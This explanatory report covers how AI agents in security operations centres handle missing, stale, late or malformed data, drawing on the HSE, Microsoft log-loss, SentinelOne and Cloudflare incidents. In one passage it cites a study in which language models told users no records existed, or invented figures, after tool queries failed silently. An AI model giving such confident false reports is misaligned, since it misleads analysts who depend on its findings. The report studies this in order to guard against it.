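# How AI systems for security incident response behave when data are missing or stale

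## What an incident-response AI depends on, and the ways its data can fail

Incident response means detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from a cyberattack or a serious system failure. In large organisations, this is usually the job of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors systems and handles security alerts. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the work into three phases. In detection, software raises alerts about suspicious activity. In analysis, people judge which alerts are real and how serious they are. In response, the team contains the attacker, removes them and restores the damaged systems. Analysis begins with triage, which means deciding whether an alert is malicious, benign or in need of further work.

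Alerts arrive faster than analysts can read them, and security operations centers (SOCs) have begun to hand parts of the job to AI systems built on large language models. A plain language model returns one response to one prompt, but many of these systems are agents, which *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes as running in a loop. An agent takes in the current state, such as an alert or a tool's output, picks an action, carries it out, and reasons over the result before picking the next one.

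An incident-response AI has only indirect evidence of an attack, from records that other software made and from lists and documents that people wrote. Any of these may be missing, out of date or wrong. When they are, the system should report what it cannot determine and limit what it does, rather than confidently make a wrong recommendation.

### One alert, from detection to containment

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*, describe an alert from their work with the SOC of a large internet company. Python.exe, the program that runs Python scripts, had connected to a malicious address. To find out how the attacker got in, an investigator works backwards through the logs. Each entry records a source, a target, what the source did to the target, and when. Many entries also include the command line, the text that started the program. In this case, four steps came before the connection.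 A download tool called aria2.exe fetched an archive named Revit.zip, the archive unpacked into a .md text file, a command renamed that file as a Python script, and Python.exe ran the script.

Most of this trail comes from endpoint logs, which individual computers keep of their own processes and files. Network logs record the connection and the web address that the archive came from. Both are telemetry, the records that systems send about their own activity. Identity logs, another kind of telemetry, record who signed in, when and from where. Some alerts depend almost entirely on identity logs, such as the "impossible traveler" alert, which fires when one account signs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told the interviewers for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) that the company already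 uses a language model to triage this alert.

Logs alone are rarely enough to settle a case. The address in the Python alert counts as malicious only because it is listed in a threat intelligence feed, a stream of outside information about attackers and their tools. An asset inventory adds what each machine is for and how much the organisation depends on it. In a small prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the agent escalated an exploit attempt against a critical web server, but closed an alert about a suspicious browser signature because the traffic came from an automated build system and nothing else looked malicious. If the inventory had mislabelled that machine, the same reasoning could have led the agent to close an alert about a real attack. The agent got all six of its test alerts right, but six synthetic alerts are very weak evidence of accuracy.

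The last input is the runbook (or playbook), a procedure for handling a given kind of incident. In many SOCs, software carries out the runbook's steps through tools installed on each computer.

The AI can produce four kinds of output from these inputs: a verdict, a report, a recommendation or an automatic action. The verdict is the smallest. In first-level triage, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), the only options are to close the alert or escalate it. For the Python alert, the verdict would be "malicious", and a report would describe the chain of events from download to connection. A recommendation might be to disconnect the computer from the network and block the address. With an automatic action, the AI would do this itself without waiting for anyone.

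A mistake does more harm at each of these steps. Nie and colleagues point out that an agent that summarises alerts poses different safety risks from one that changes access-control policies. After reviewing 100 peer-reviewed papers, they conclude that researchers have built agents that can act, but have not yet set limits on the agents' authority or made their behaviour auditable.

### Five ways the data can fail

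Data are missing when the record does not exist or the system cannot reach it. In the Python case, the logs held no entry for Python.exe running the script, so a tool that follows only recorded links traced Python.exe back to Explorer.exe, the harmless Windows desktop program. Li, Shen and colleagues sort such gaps by whether an event, an entity or an entity's attribute is absent, and they found mostly mundane causes. Collection software filters out or merges bulky file records. Virtual and external devices are hard to log. Storage fills up, and the SOC deletes old logs to make room. One browser sends every request through a single domain, so the log shows the connection but not its real destination.

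Late data are accurate but arrive after the decision they were needed for. PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), gives an example from the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE). On 13 May, a security provider emailed the HSE's security team about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, going back to 7 May. The attacker set off the ransomware at about one o'clock the next morning. People caused some of the delay, because the antivirus software had raised alerts days earlier and nobody acted on them properly.

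Stale data, unlike missing data, are available when needed, but they describe conditions that have since changed. The HSE, for example, had no up-to-date central register of its applications, and HHS's *Lessons Learned from the HSE Cyber Attack* (2022), a briefing from the US health department, notes that staff spent a significant amount of time during the response gathering that information. How quickly data go stale depends on the source. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), which presents a method for specifying what business agents must and must not do, gives a sample rule that telemetry be no more than 15 minutes old. A list of which hospital owns which server, however, can stay accurate for months.

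Malformed data arrive on time, but the software cannot read them or reads them wrongly. An unreadable data file triggered the November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, a company whose network carries and filters traffic for other organisations' websites. Malformed data can also do damage without causing a crash. Song mentions records with mixed units, and empty fields that mean three different things.

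Deliberately suppressed data are those that an attacker erased or kept from being written. In query results, their absence looks like any other gap, but it is evidence of an attack because the attack caused it. A gap caused by a full disk is not evidence of an attack, since a disk is no more likely to be full on an attacked computer than on a healthy one.

### No record and no event

Suppose an agent searches the network log for a program's outside connections and gets zero rows. The program may have made no connection. It may have made one that is missing from the log because the sensor was off or the record had expired. Or the query may have failed because the agent searched for "python" where the log stores "Python.exe", or because a timeout came back as an empty list. An agent that reads all three as "no connection" will be right often enough that nobody notices the habit.

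*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the failed-query case on live commercial services. One of them searches for people by job and company size. A query for seniority "vp" and size "51,200" returned 28,417 people. With "vice_president" in place of "vp", it returned none, because the service did not use that term. With the size written "51-200", it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter, because the server had dropped the filter. All of these calls returned a success code and no error message. The dropped filter is arguably worse than the empty result, since a careful reader might at least question a count of zero.

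The researchers then tested language models on such services. The models noticed the silent failure in 12% of cases and repaired it in none. In 41% they wrongly told the user that no such records existed, and in another 12% they made up a figure. These rates do not carry over directly to a SOC, because the tasks were business searches and the researchers chose parameters whose accepted terms the documentation did not fully list. But a log search also depends on exact field names and values. A simple fix worked in the study: adding the list of accepted terms to the tool's machine-readable description reduced failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

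Song proposes tagging every required piece of evidence with one of four statuses: resolved, empty match (the lookup worked and found nothing), lookup error, or stale. Unless every required item is resolved, the agent may only abstain or escalate, and it must name the missing item. Whether an empty match counts as proof of absence depends on how much of the relevant activity the source records, which the rule writers must decide in advance. The scheme is sensible, but Song illustrates it with worked cases and does not test it in a controlled experiment. The SilentProbe results also reveal a flaw in it. When a server misinterprets a query, it returns a success code, so the software would tag the error as an empty match.

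Comparing results can catch some of these failures. Li, Guo and colleagues detected dropped filters by running the same query with and without the filter and checking whether the results differed. An investigating agent could do the same, or it could search for an event it knows took place. If the search doesn't find that event, the agent can't treat an empty result as evidence that nothing happened.

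A wrong status can mislead as badly as an empty result. On 10 May 2021 one of the Irish hospitals asked its security provider whether to worry about alerts for Cobalt Strike, a tool that ransomware groups often use. The provider replied that the antivirus software had dealt with the threat and the risk was low. But PwC found that the software had detected the files on two systems and failed to quarantine them. The hospital opened no investigation, and the ransomware ran there four days later.

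### How much an empty log should change the verdict

In a hypothetical example, a new program appears on a computer. Judging from past experience, programs like it have a 10% chance of being malicious. Malicious ones contact an outside server 80% of the time, while benign ones never do. A working sensor records 95% of contacts. The agent searches the network log and finds no contact.

If the sensor was working, a malicious program could have left no record in two ways. It made no contact (20%), or it made one that the sensor missed (80% × 5% = 4%). Together that is 24%. A benign program leaves no record every time. Bayes' rule weighs each explanation by its prior chance and by how well it predicts the evidence:

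$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{no record}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.24}{0.10 \times 0.24 + 0.90 \times 1} = \frac{0.024}{0.924} \approx 2.6\%$$

If the sensor was off, malicious and benign programs alike leave no record, so the 24% becomes 100% and the search teaches the agent nothing:

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{no record}) = \frac{0.10 \times 1}{0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 1} = 10\%$$

If the sensor had an even chance of being off, a malicious program leaves no record with probability 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.62:

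$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{no record}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.62}{0.10 \times 0.62 + 0.90 \times 1} = \frac{0.062}{0.962} \approx 6.4\%$$

So the same empty result supports an estimate anywhere from 2.6% to 10%, depending on whether the sensor was working, which the network log does not show. An agent that assumes the sensor was working when it was off understates the risk almost fourfold. Running the search again does not change the estimate of 6.4%, but confirmation that the sensor was working lowers it to 2.6%, and proof that it was off raises it to 10%. The agent does not need to be certain, because even with a 5% chance that the sensor was off, the estimate is about 3.0%, close to the 2.6% for a sensor that certainly worked.

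All of this assumes that sensors fail for reasons unrelated to the program. Suppression breaks that assumption. Suppose that the sensor is off on 5% of computers with a benign program and on 50% of those with a malicious one, because attackers switch it off. Then finding the sensor off is itself a warning:

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{sensor off}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.050}{0.095} \approx 53\%$$

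Whether 3%, 6% or 53% justifies cutting off the computer depends on what each kind of mistake would cost.

### What a system can do when its data fail

A system degrades gracefully when it loses function in proportion to the input it loses, avoids harmful output, and makes the loss visible. The nearest official term is *fail soft*, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses for the selective shutdown of affected, non-essential functions. Google's guidance on resilient systems adds that a degraded system should tell users clearly about stale data and security risks, and should switch off features that are no longer safe. If the Python investigation had lost its network logs, an AI that degraded gracefully would still have traced the script through the endpoint logs. It would also have stated that it could not rule out other connections, and it would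 have stopped isolating computers on its own.

When an all-or-nothing check cannot run, the system either lets the activity through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed), and the designer has to choose which. Google's example is a list of who may use what. If the list does not load, a system that fails open admits everyone and one that fails closed admits no one.

A system that fails stale keeps running on the last version of its data known to be good. After its outages, Cloudflare made this its first choice wherever possible, and otherwise decides case by case whether to fail open or closed. Failing stale requires an old version that is recent enough to use. For example, yesterday's list of malicious addresses will still catch most of yesterday's attackers but will miss an address that appeared this morning.

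An AI system abstains when it declines to give a verdict or take an action because the evidence does not support one. It escalates when it passes the case to a human, with what is known and what is missing. Song distinguishes the two so that a SOC can tell whether a case stalled for lack of evidence or because the decision was too risky for a machine to make.

While an AI abstains from containment, the suspicious program keeps running, which in practice is failing open. Escalating takes up analysts' time. At the company that Li, Shen and colleagues studied, hundreds of high-priority alerts a day still needed manual investigation after filtering, at 10 to 20 minutes each. A hundred such alerts would take an analyst 17 to 33 hours.

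### Why no default is safe

Under NIST's definitions, a *fail safe* system prevents damage when it fails, but the failure might still let an attacker in. A *fail secure* system stays secure when it fails, but the failure might still damage something, and hospitals have been harmed by both kinds of failure.

In April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent out an update that mistook svchost.exe, a core Windows file, for a virus. The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010) reported that the software quarantined the file and the computers then restarted endlessly. The update also disabled network access, which made the clean-up harder. No attacker was involved, but the wrong verdict and automatic block disrupted hospitals. About a third of those in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries and postponed some elective surgery,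 according to CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem*.

Security software can cause similar harm without issuing a verdict. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found service disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with available data (34%) after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024.

The Irish attack shows the harm that can follow when security software detects a threat but doesn't block it. On 31 March 2021, more than six weeks before the ransomware ran, the HSE's antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools common among ransomware groups, on the first infected workstation. The software was in monitor mode, so it recorded the commands without blocking them. Blocking them might not have ended the attack, since the attacker already had lasting access to that machine. Still, the Irish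 Department of Health faced the same attacker, installed blocking software on most of its systems after a warning on 13 May, and stopped the ransomware across the vast majority of them. The HSE had to switch off all its IT systems on 14 May. Staff went back to pen and paper, and recovery took more than four months.

An attacker can also exploit whichever default the defenders choose for missing logs. If the AI allows activity when logs are missing, the attacker can cut the logs to avoid being blocked. If it isolates machines instead, the same tactic can make the AI take a hospital offline. Google warns of a similar risk when it advises against letting outside signals, which an attacker might fake, force a whole fleet of servers into an outage.

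Google advises organisations to decide in advance the minimum level of security they will accept, and then find ways to keep critical services running within that limit. It also recommends a change budget, which limits how many changes automation can make before a human has to approve more. For an incident-response AI, that could mean permission to isolate up to five office computers a day without approval, but no permission to isolate a server that a hospital ward depends on.

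## Security logs that vanished without warning at Microsoft

A rule for handling missing logs helps only if someone notices that they are missing. In September 2024, Microsoft lost some of the security logs from several cloud services. Customers could still search their logs, but some searches returned fewer records than they should have. Microsoft's notice to customers is dated 3 October, a month after the loss began.

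The loss affected four security products. Entra manages accounts and records sign-ins. Sentinel gathers logs from many sources into one store, where detection rules search them and raise alerts. Defender for Cloud looks for threats to cloud servers and applications, and Purview guards against leaks of sensitive data. The year before, according to Cybersecurity Dive, US officials had reviewed similar logs and discovered an attack on Microsoft's email service in which the attackers stole more than 60,000 State Department emails.

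### How the logs disappeared

Microsoft's monitoring agents, which are ordinary software and not AI, collect log records and upload them to a central platform. In 2024 its engineers changed the log-collection service to fix an unrelated limit. According to the company's incident review, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month*, the threads that sent the data could then deadlock, or wait on one another forever, if the service signaled an agent to switch upload addresses in quick succession during an upload. More threads gradually got stuck until the agent could upload nothing.

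The rest of the program kept collecting records and saving them to a local cache. A restart cleared the deadlock, and the collector then uploaded whatever was in the cache. But the cache had a size limit, and once it was full, new records overwrote the oldest ones. The bug therefore delayed some records and destroyed others. Losing the oldest records can make it harder for an investigator to work backwards and find how an attacker got in.

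The failures began at around 23:00 UTC on 2 September, according to the review as quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs*. Microsoft detected them on 5 September. Two weeks later it began restarting the collectors periodically, a partly effective workaround. Ferreira's *Multiple Services* (cloudscout.one, 2024), a record of the customer notice, shows that the workaround delayed some customers' logs. It also shows that Microsoft posted the notice on 3 October and announced the final review on 15 October.

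The date of the repair is less clear. In mid-October a Microsoft vice president said that the company had rolled back a service change. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024), published a few days later, still expected a permanent fix by the end of the month. Mitiga also listed the dates that Microsoft gave for each service:

| Service | Period with incomplete logs (2024) |
|---|---|
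| Entra, Sentinel, Azure Monitor (log collection) | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Healthcare APIs (medical data exchange) | 7 to 20 September |
| Azure Logic Apps (automated workflows) | 8 to 20 September |
| Azure Trusted Signing (software signatures) | 8 to 27 September |
| Power Platform (business apps and reports) | 9 to 19 September |
| Azure Virtual Desktop | 14 to 29 September |

The first notice gave a shorter period, 2 to 19 September, as quoted in Stewart's *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products*. An investigator who relied on it would have trusted the sign-in logs for the following two weeks, which were also incomplete. Some customers may not have been notified. Microsoft said it had told everyone affected, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two organisations that had lost data and heard nothing.

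### Nine months of incomplete sign-ins

Defender for Cloud Apps, a separate product from Defender for Cloud, monitors how people use cloud applications and warns of unusual sign-ins. On 16 March 2026 Microsoft disclosed that some Entra sign-ins had not been reaching it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* reports from Microsoft's notice that a code change on 17 February 2025 caused the gap, which lasted until 17 November, and that Microsoft deployed the fix on 30 November. It is unclear why the gap ended 13 days before the fix.

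Only certain administrators at affected organisations can open the notice, so outsiders cannot check those dates against the original. The notice's title is public, and itelio's *A subset of Entra ID login events unavailable within Microsoft Defender* reproduces it. "A subset" means that Defender received some sign-ins throughout the nine months and missed others, but the title does not give the size of the subset.

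Microsoft said that the missing sign-ins had always been available in Entra itself, but that helps only customers who still had those records when they learned of the gap. Mitiga, which sells long-term log storage, says that organisations typically keep logs in systems like Sentinel for 30 to 90 days. The disclosure came 119 days after the gap ended, so an organisation that kept its Entra logs for 90 days would no longer have had any from that period.

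### Late data at SentinelOne

SentinelOne, whose software monitors computers for attacks, had a different problem on 6 July 2026. At 06:58 UTC it posted a status notice, *Delayed Data Ingestion* (2026), warning that new security events, asset inventories and alerts might be slow to appear. It had found the cause by 10:23 and restored the service by 15:50, almost nine hours after the first post, but was still working through a backlog.

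SentinelOne told customers to expect a surge in delayed alerts and said it did not indicate new or ongoing threats. That is fair for the surge as a whole, but any single alert could still be about a real attack from that morning, and the attacker would have had hours to work since then. An AI that closed the whole backlog because of the notice could make a serious mistake.

### What an AI would have seen

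Nobody reported an AI failure in any of these incidents, so any account of what an AI would have done is an inference from the data it would have received.

Suppose that in September 2024 an AI was investigating a possibly stolen account and queried Sentinel for the account's sign-ins over the past week. If there had been 40 sign-ins but the records of two were lost, the AI would have received a normal-looking list of 38, with no error message.

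The verdict depends on which two sign-ins are missing. If they are the attacker's, the account looks uncompromised. If they are the owner's earlier sign-ins from a hotel in Lisbon, today's sign-in from the same hotel looks like the first from Portugal, and the AI may lock out a legitimate user. Making the AI more suspicious in general would help it miss fewer attackers, but it would also lock out more legitimate users.

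Missing logs might also keep the AI from starting at all. An "impossible traveler" alert needs records of two sign-ins, so if either is lost, no alert fires and the AI has no case in which to abstain or escalate. Microsoft's review acknowledged that the gaps might have affected customers' alerts.

The Defender for Cloud Apps gap could have caused problems even after the fix, because the product learns what is normal from past sign-ins. Office 365 for IT Pros pointed out that nine months of incomplete history could have skewed that baseline.

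The SentinelOne delay would have been the easiest to spot. An AI that checked the newest record from any computer would have found that it was hours old, but one that searched only for a suspicious program on a single laptop would have gotten zero rows and no sign of the delay.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a short message that a log source sends at regular intervals, perhaps once a minute. If several in a row fail to arrive, the monitoring system raises an alarm. Microsoft's *Monitor the health of your data connectors* describes a Sentinel dashboard that shows the heartbeat status of the collection software on each machine and when the last log arrived. Heartbeats work well for detecting that someone has switched off a sensor or that a connection has failed.

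Heartbeat monitoring works badly when only part of the system fails. In September 2024 the collectors were running normally except for their uploads, so a heartbeat sent by another route could have continued throughout. Sending the heartbeat by the same route as the logs would fix that, but Microsoft warns that such a heartbeat can be delayed like any other log, and these delays can set off false alarms.

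Alerts that keep arriving can be just as misleading. WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) describes how a background task stopped delivering some Microsoft 365 telemetry to the company's monitoring service for more than two days in January, while Microsoft 365's built-in alerts kept working.

Sentinel also keeps a table of connection failures, which an AI could query. But the table covers only selected sources, and it records errors that might clear up on their own only after they have lasted more than 60 minutes. An AI could therefore find no failure in the table even though a connection had been failing for most of an hour.

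### Expected and received volume

The next check compares the number of records received with the usual number. NVISO's *Data Connector Health Monitoring on Microsoft Sentinel* (2023) describes a view that lists the expected count, the actual count and an anomaly score for each log table. A newer preview feature, covered in SOC Automators' *New Sentinel data ingestion reports make your life easier*, adds the average daily volume and flags unusual changes. These checks can catch a source that still sends heartbeats but has lost half its records.

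Small losses are much harder to catch, even when the lost records are important. Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building AI agents, failed to log some administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering Agent Logging Gaps In Copilot Studio* (2026). The unlogged actions included changes to an agent's authentication and logging settings, which an attacker might well want to make. Microsoft restored logging for the four missing event types by 5 October, but two of them later became unreliable again.

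Suppose such events make up 50 of the 100,000 records in a table each day, and the daily total normally varies by 5,000. Losing all 50 would change the total by 0.05%, far too little to notice. Counting each event type separately would help detect losses of common events, but if an event normally happens twice a month, two weeks without one is only weak evidence that logs are missing.

A long partial loss of logs can also become part of the baseline. If the expected count comes from the previous month, then a month after the loss begins, it will match the reduced volume. The system may then raise an alarm when full logging resumes, even though it failed to raise one when the logs were lost.

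Comparing two copies of the same data avoids both problems. During the Defender for Cloud Apps gap, Entra still held every sign-in, so a daily comparison of the two could have shown the shortfall on the first day, however small. But the copies must reach the SOC by different routes. In September 2024, Entra's logs passed through Azure Monitor on their way to Sentinel, Purview and Defender for Cloud, so the copies in those three products could have matched and still been incomplete.

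A SOC can also create test events, for example by signing in with a dummy account every hour and checking that each sign-in appears in the log. If 5% of sign-ins vanish at random, the chance that at least one of a day's 24 tests vanishes is:

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 71\%$$

After three days it is about 98%. But losses are often not random. Test sign-ins would not have revealed the Copilot Studio gap, because sign-ins are a different type of event.

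### Event time and arrival time

To recognise late data, an AI needs to know when an event happened and when its record arrived. Boon and Hartong (2026), in *It's about time*, followed a single event through Microsoft's security software and found three times attached to it: when the event happened according to the computer's own clock, when the cloud service received the record, and when the record became searchable.

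In one test on a connected Windows computer, the sensor uploaded ordinary events about every two minutes. It uploaded about 32 urgent event types, such as antivirus detections, after a median wait of 1.19 seconds. If a user closes a laptop for the night, its events stay on it until morning.

Even a short delay in a record's arrival can make a detection rule miss an event. Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules* gives the example of a rule that runs every five minutes and searches the last five minutes of events. If an event happens at 12:04 and its record arrives at 12:06, the 12:05 run is too early to find it, and the 12:10 run misses it because it searches only events from 12:05 onwards.

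Searching back seven minutes instead of five solves this, because the 12:10 run then covers events from 12:03. But that run would also find a 12:04 event that arrived immediately, which the 12:05 run had already reported. Microsoft's solution also requires the record to have arrived within the last five minutes. Each record then counts once if it is no more than two minutes late. The rule would still miss events from the laptop that was closed overnight.

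An AI can apply the same idea to its own searches. If nearly all of a source's records arrive within 20 minutes, the AI should treat the most recent 20 minutes as incomplete. It should also order events by when they happened. Otherwise, if the record of a download arrives after the record of the connection it led to, the AI will place the connection before the download.

The main limitation is that delay can be measured only for records that arrive, so the records that Microsoft's collectors overwrote would not have raised the average delay. Clocks can also be wrong. Boon and Hartong give the example of a computer whose clock is 42 minutes fast, which stamps every event 42 minutes into the future. Many of its records would seem to arrive before the events happened, which reveals the error. A slow clock is harder to spot because its error looks like a delay.

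### A completeness label on every result

The AI will benefit from these checks only if it sees their results when it runs a query. A simple way to provide them is to attach a completeness label to the query's results. For the possibly stolen account, the label might show that the query finished without errors, that the newest record is four minutes old, and that this week's sign-in volume is 12% below normal. The AI could then report that it found no suspicious sign-ins but that some records were probably missing. It should not close the case based on that search alone.

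The label should also show whether the query itself succeeded. In a July 2026 change to its Entra documentation, Microsoft (2026) warned that a search of the sign-in logs may show no results when the server has refused the request because of heavy demand. The refusal has its own error code, but administrators may see it only if they inspect the network traffic. A search that worked earlier can therefore come back empty. The tool that connects the AI to the logs should pass the error on, then retry with shorter date ranges, as Microsoft recommends.

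A label that marks logs as complete is only as reliable as the checks behind it. On 3 September 2024, Microsoft had not yet detected the fault, so a label based on its notices would have marked the logs as complete. For Defender for Cloud Apps, such a label would have been wrong for 13 months, from the start of the gap until the disclosure.

### Reopening closed cases

Late records are useful only if someone goes back to the cases they affect. When the AI closes a case, it should therefore save not only its verdict but also the queries it ran, the period each one covered, the results and their completeness labels. When a record arrives late, the software checks whether the event falls within the period of a saved query on the same source. If so, it runs the query again. If the result has changed in a way that could alter the verdict, it reopens the case.

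For example, an AI might have closed a case at 09:00 on 6 July 2026 because it found no outside connections from a suspicious program. If a record of an 08:30 connection arrived that afternoon, the software would repeat the search and reopen the case. It would have to do this for many cases at once, since a whole morning's data was late. It could sensibly start with the cases that the AI closed because a search found nothing.

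A SOC should also reopen cases when a supplier discloses a gap, because records that never arrive can't trigger a review. Microsoft told customers that the Defender for Cloud Apps gap required no further action. Office 365 for IT Pros disagreed and advised customers to review every investigation from those nine months that had relied on the product's sign-in data. A SOC that had saved its queries could list those investigations in minutes, but if it had kept only the verdicts, someone would have to go through nine months of closed cases.

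## A malformed input file at Cloudflare: crash, wrong score or last good version

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a file that reached every machine on time but had the wrong contents. Websites that rely on the company showed error pages from shortly before 11:30 UTC until about 14:30. Cloudflare was replacing the software that handles its traffic, so two versions read the same bad file. The newer version crashed, while the older one kept running and gave every visitor the same meaningless score.

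### How the detector worked

Every request to a Cloudflare customer's website passes through a proxy, a program that applies the customer's security settings before sending the request on. One part of the proxy, Bot Management, estimates whether a person or an automated program sent the request. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, the result is a number from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a human). A machine-learning model produces most of these scores. Customers write rules that use them, such as blocking every request that scores below 30.

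A score of zero is outside this scale and means that Bot Management did not evaluate the request. The documentation warns that a zero does not mean the request is safe or human.

The model bases its prediction on features, which are individual traits of a request. According to Cloudflare's review of the outage (2025), a feature file listed these traits. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and the network then sent it to every machine. Cloudflare wanted the file to spread quickly because bot operators change their tactics fast. The model used about 60 features, and the proxy reserved memory for up to 200.

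### From a permission change to an oversized file

At 11:05 engineers began changing the permissions on the database, which kept its tables in two places. Users normally searched "default", while "r0" held the underlying data. Before the change, a user who asked for a table's columns saw only those in "default". Afterwards, the same request also returned the columns in "r0".

The new permissions worked as intended. The fault was in the query that built the feature file, which retrieved the table's columns without specifying a database. The query now also returned duplicates from "r0", and each duplicate row became another feature in the file.

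Cloudflare wrote in its review that the file doubled in size, but also that it contained more than 200 features. Doubling 60 features gives only 120, so the count must have more than tripled, and Cloudflare does not explain the discrepancy. The difference matters when designing a check, because a file with 120 features would have been within the limit. The proxy might then have loaded it and scored requests using duplicated inputs, without raising an error.

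### One bad file, two outcomes

The newer proxy compared the number of features with the limit and correctly produced an error. But the next line of code was written as if no error could occur, with no fallback if one did, so the program crashed. Visitors received HTTP 5xx codes, which report a server-side failure.

The older proxy returned no errors. It failed to compute the scores and gave all traffic a zero. What happened next depended on each customer's rules. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* lists several sample rules, and a zero affects them differently:

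| Customer's rule | Normal effect | Effect when every score is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Block scores below 30, except known good bots | Blocks likely bots | Blocks every human visitor |
| Block a score of exactly 1 | Blocks near-certain bots | Blocks no one |
| Challenge scores from 2 to 29 | Makes likely bots pass a test | Challenges no one |

Cloudflare reported many false positives among customers with bot-blocking rules, and no impact on customers whose rules did not use the score. It did not mention bots getting through, though the two narrower rules would have let them in. The same zero score could therefore make one website fail closed and another fail open, even though neither owner had chosen that behavior.

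The zero was a confident wrong output because the rules treated it as a measured score. A rule that blocks everything below 30 also blocks a zero, which would indicate a bot even more strongly than a 1. A safer design would store "not computed" in a separate field, so that no rule could treat it as a low score. Customers can also protect themselves by writing the rule as "from 1 to 29" and adding a separate rule for zero.

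The crash was easy to notice. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, recorded HTTP 500 errors from about 11:30. Cloudflare's automated test caught the problem at 11:31, and engineers were investigating a minute later. Zero scores, by contrast, cause no server errors. In the customer's records, each wrongly blocked person looks like a bot the rule caught, so the customer might think the protection was working unusually well. Cloudflare's timeline does not show when anyone noticed the zeros.

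A wrong score did less damage than a crash where nothing depended on the score. So at 13:05 the responders moved two internal services onto the older proxy, which produced wrong scores instead of crashing, and errors fell.

A SOC may also receive these scores, since Cloudflare's *Bot management* says that customers can export them to outside log stores, where an AI might use them as evidence. An AI investigating one of the affected websites that day could have found a zero beside every request, concluded that a huge bot attack was under way, and recommended blocking everyone. To catch such a mistake, the AI should check which detection engine produced each score, which the export can include, before trusting the number. It could also look at the spread of scores, since real visitors almost never all get the same one.

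### Why the responders suspected an attack

The website errors came and went because engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Every five minutes, the network received either a good file or a bad one. If half the cluster had been updated and the query ran on a random part, the network would have a one in eight chance of receiving three good files in a row and looking healthy for about 15 minutes. Eventually the whole cluster was producing bad files, and the errors became constant.

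Internal faults don't usually clear up and return like this, so the team suspected a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers flood a target with traffic. Cloudflare had recently seen a series of large DDoS attacks.

Then Cloudflare's status page went down too. The page runs entirely outside Cloudflare's own infrastructure, so some responders thought an attacker might be targeting both. Cloudflare later called the failure a coincidence.

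A hypothetical calculation shows how persuasive such a coincidence can be. Suppose the responders first put the chance of an attack at 30%. An attacker would also take down the status page 5% of the time, while without an attack it would happen to fail in the same hour 0.1% of the time. Then:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{page down}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.05}{0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.70 \times 0.001} \approx 96\%$$

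The 0.1% may be too low, because a big outage sends many people to the status page at once, which could overload it without any attacker. If the figure is really 2%, the estimate falls to 52%. An AI that treated the two failures as independent would therefore be far too confident that there was an attack.

The times at which the network received each new file would have been more useful than further evidence of failure, since an attack and a bad file would both have caused failures. A bad file explains why the errors started and stopped on a five-minute schedule, which an attacker would have had no reason to follow. An AI investigating an outage should therefore have access to records of recent changes as well as security logs. If it can't see the change records, it should report that it has not ruled out an internal fault.

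The wrong theory delayed responders, who tried traffic controls and account limits before they became confident, at 13:37, that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped new files at 14:24 and had an earlier version running worldwide by 14:30.

The login page for Cloudflare's dashboard relied on Turnstile, a Cloudflare tool for telling people from bots. Turnstile was down, so a customer whose rule was blocking real visitors might have been unable to sign in and switch it off. Security controls also kept Cloudflare's staff from tools they needed, according to *Code Orange* (2025), the company's repair plan that followed. An incident-response AI that signs in through the system it is supposed to repair could be locked out in the same way.

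### Refusing the file and using the previous one

The repair plan identified two places where the software could have contained the failure. When Bot Management could not read the new file, it should have used defaults that Cloudflare had already validated. If Bot Management failed anyway, the proxy should have let traffic through.

By May 2026 Cloudflare had set a fixed order for handling data that its software can't read. The software first rejects the data and keeps using the old configuration. If no old configuration is available, Bot Management fails open. For other products, engineers decided case by case whether a reduced service was better than none.

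This order would have worked very well on 18 November, because the previous good file was only minutes old and using it would have barely reduced accuracy.

For the last step, failing open, Cloudflare's repair plan proposes letting traffic pass with "a passable classification", while the review of a second outage, by Cloudflare (2025), proposes passing it without a score. Passing it without a score is better. If the software made up a score of 50, rules would stop blocking real people, but the logs would show a 50 for requests that Bot Management never evaluated. An AI reading those logs later could not distinguish the real scores from the invented ones.

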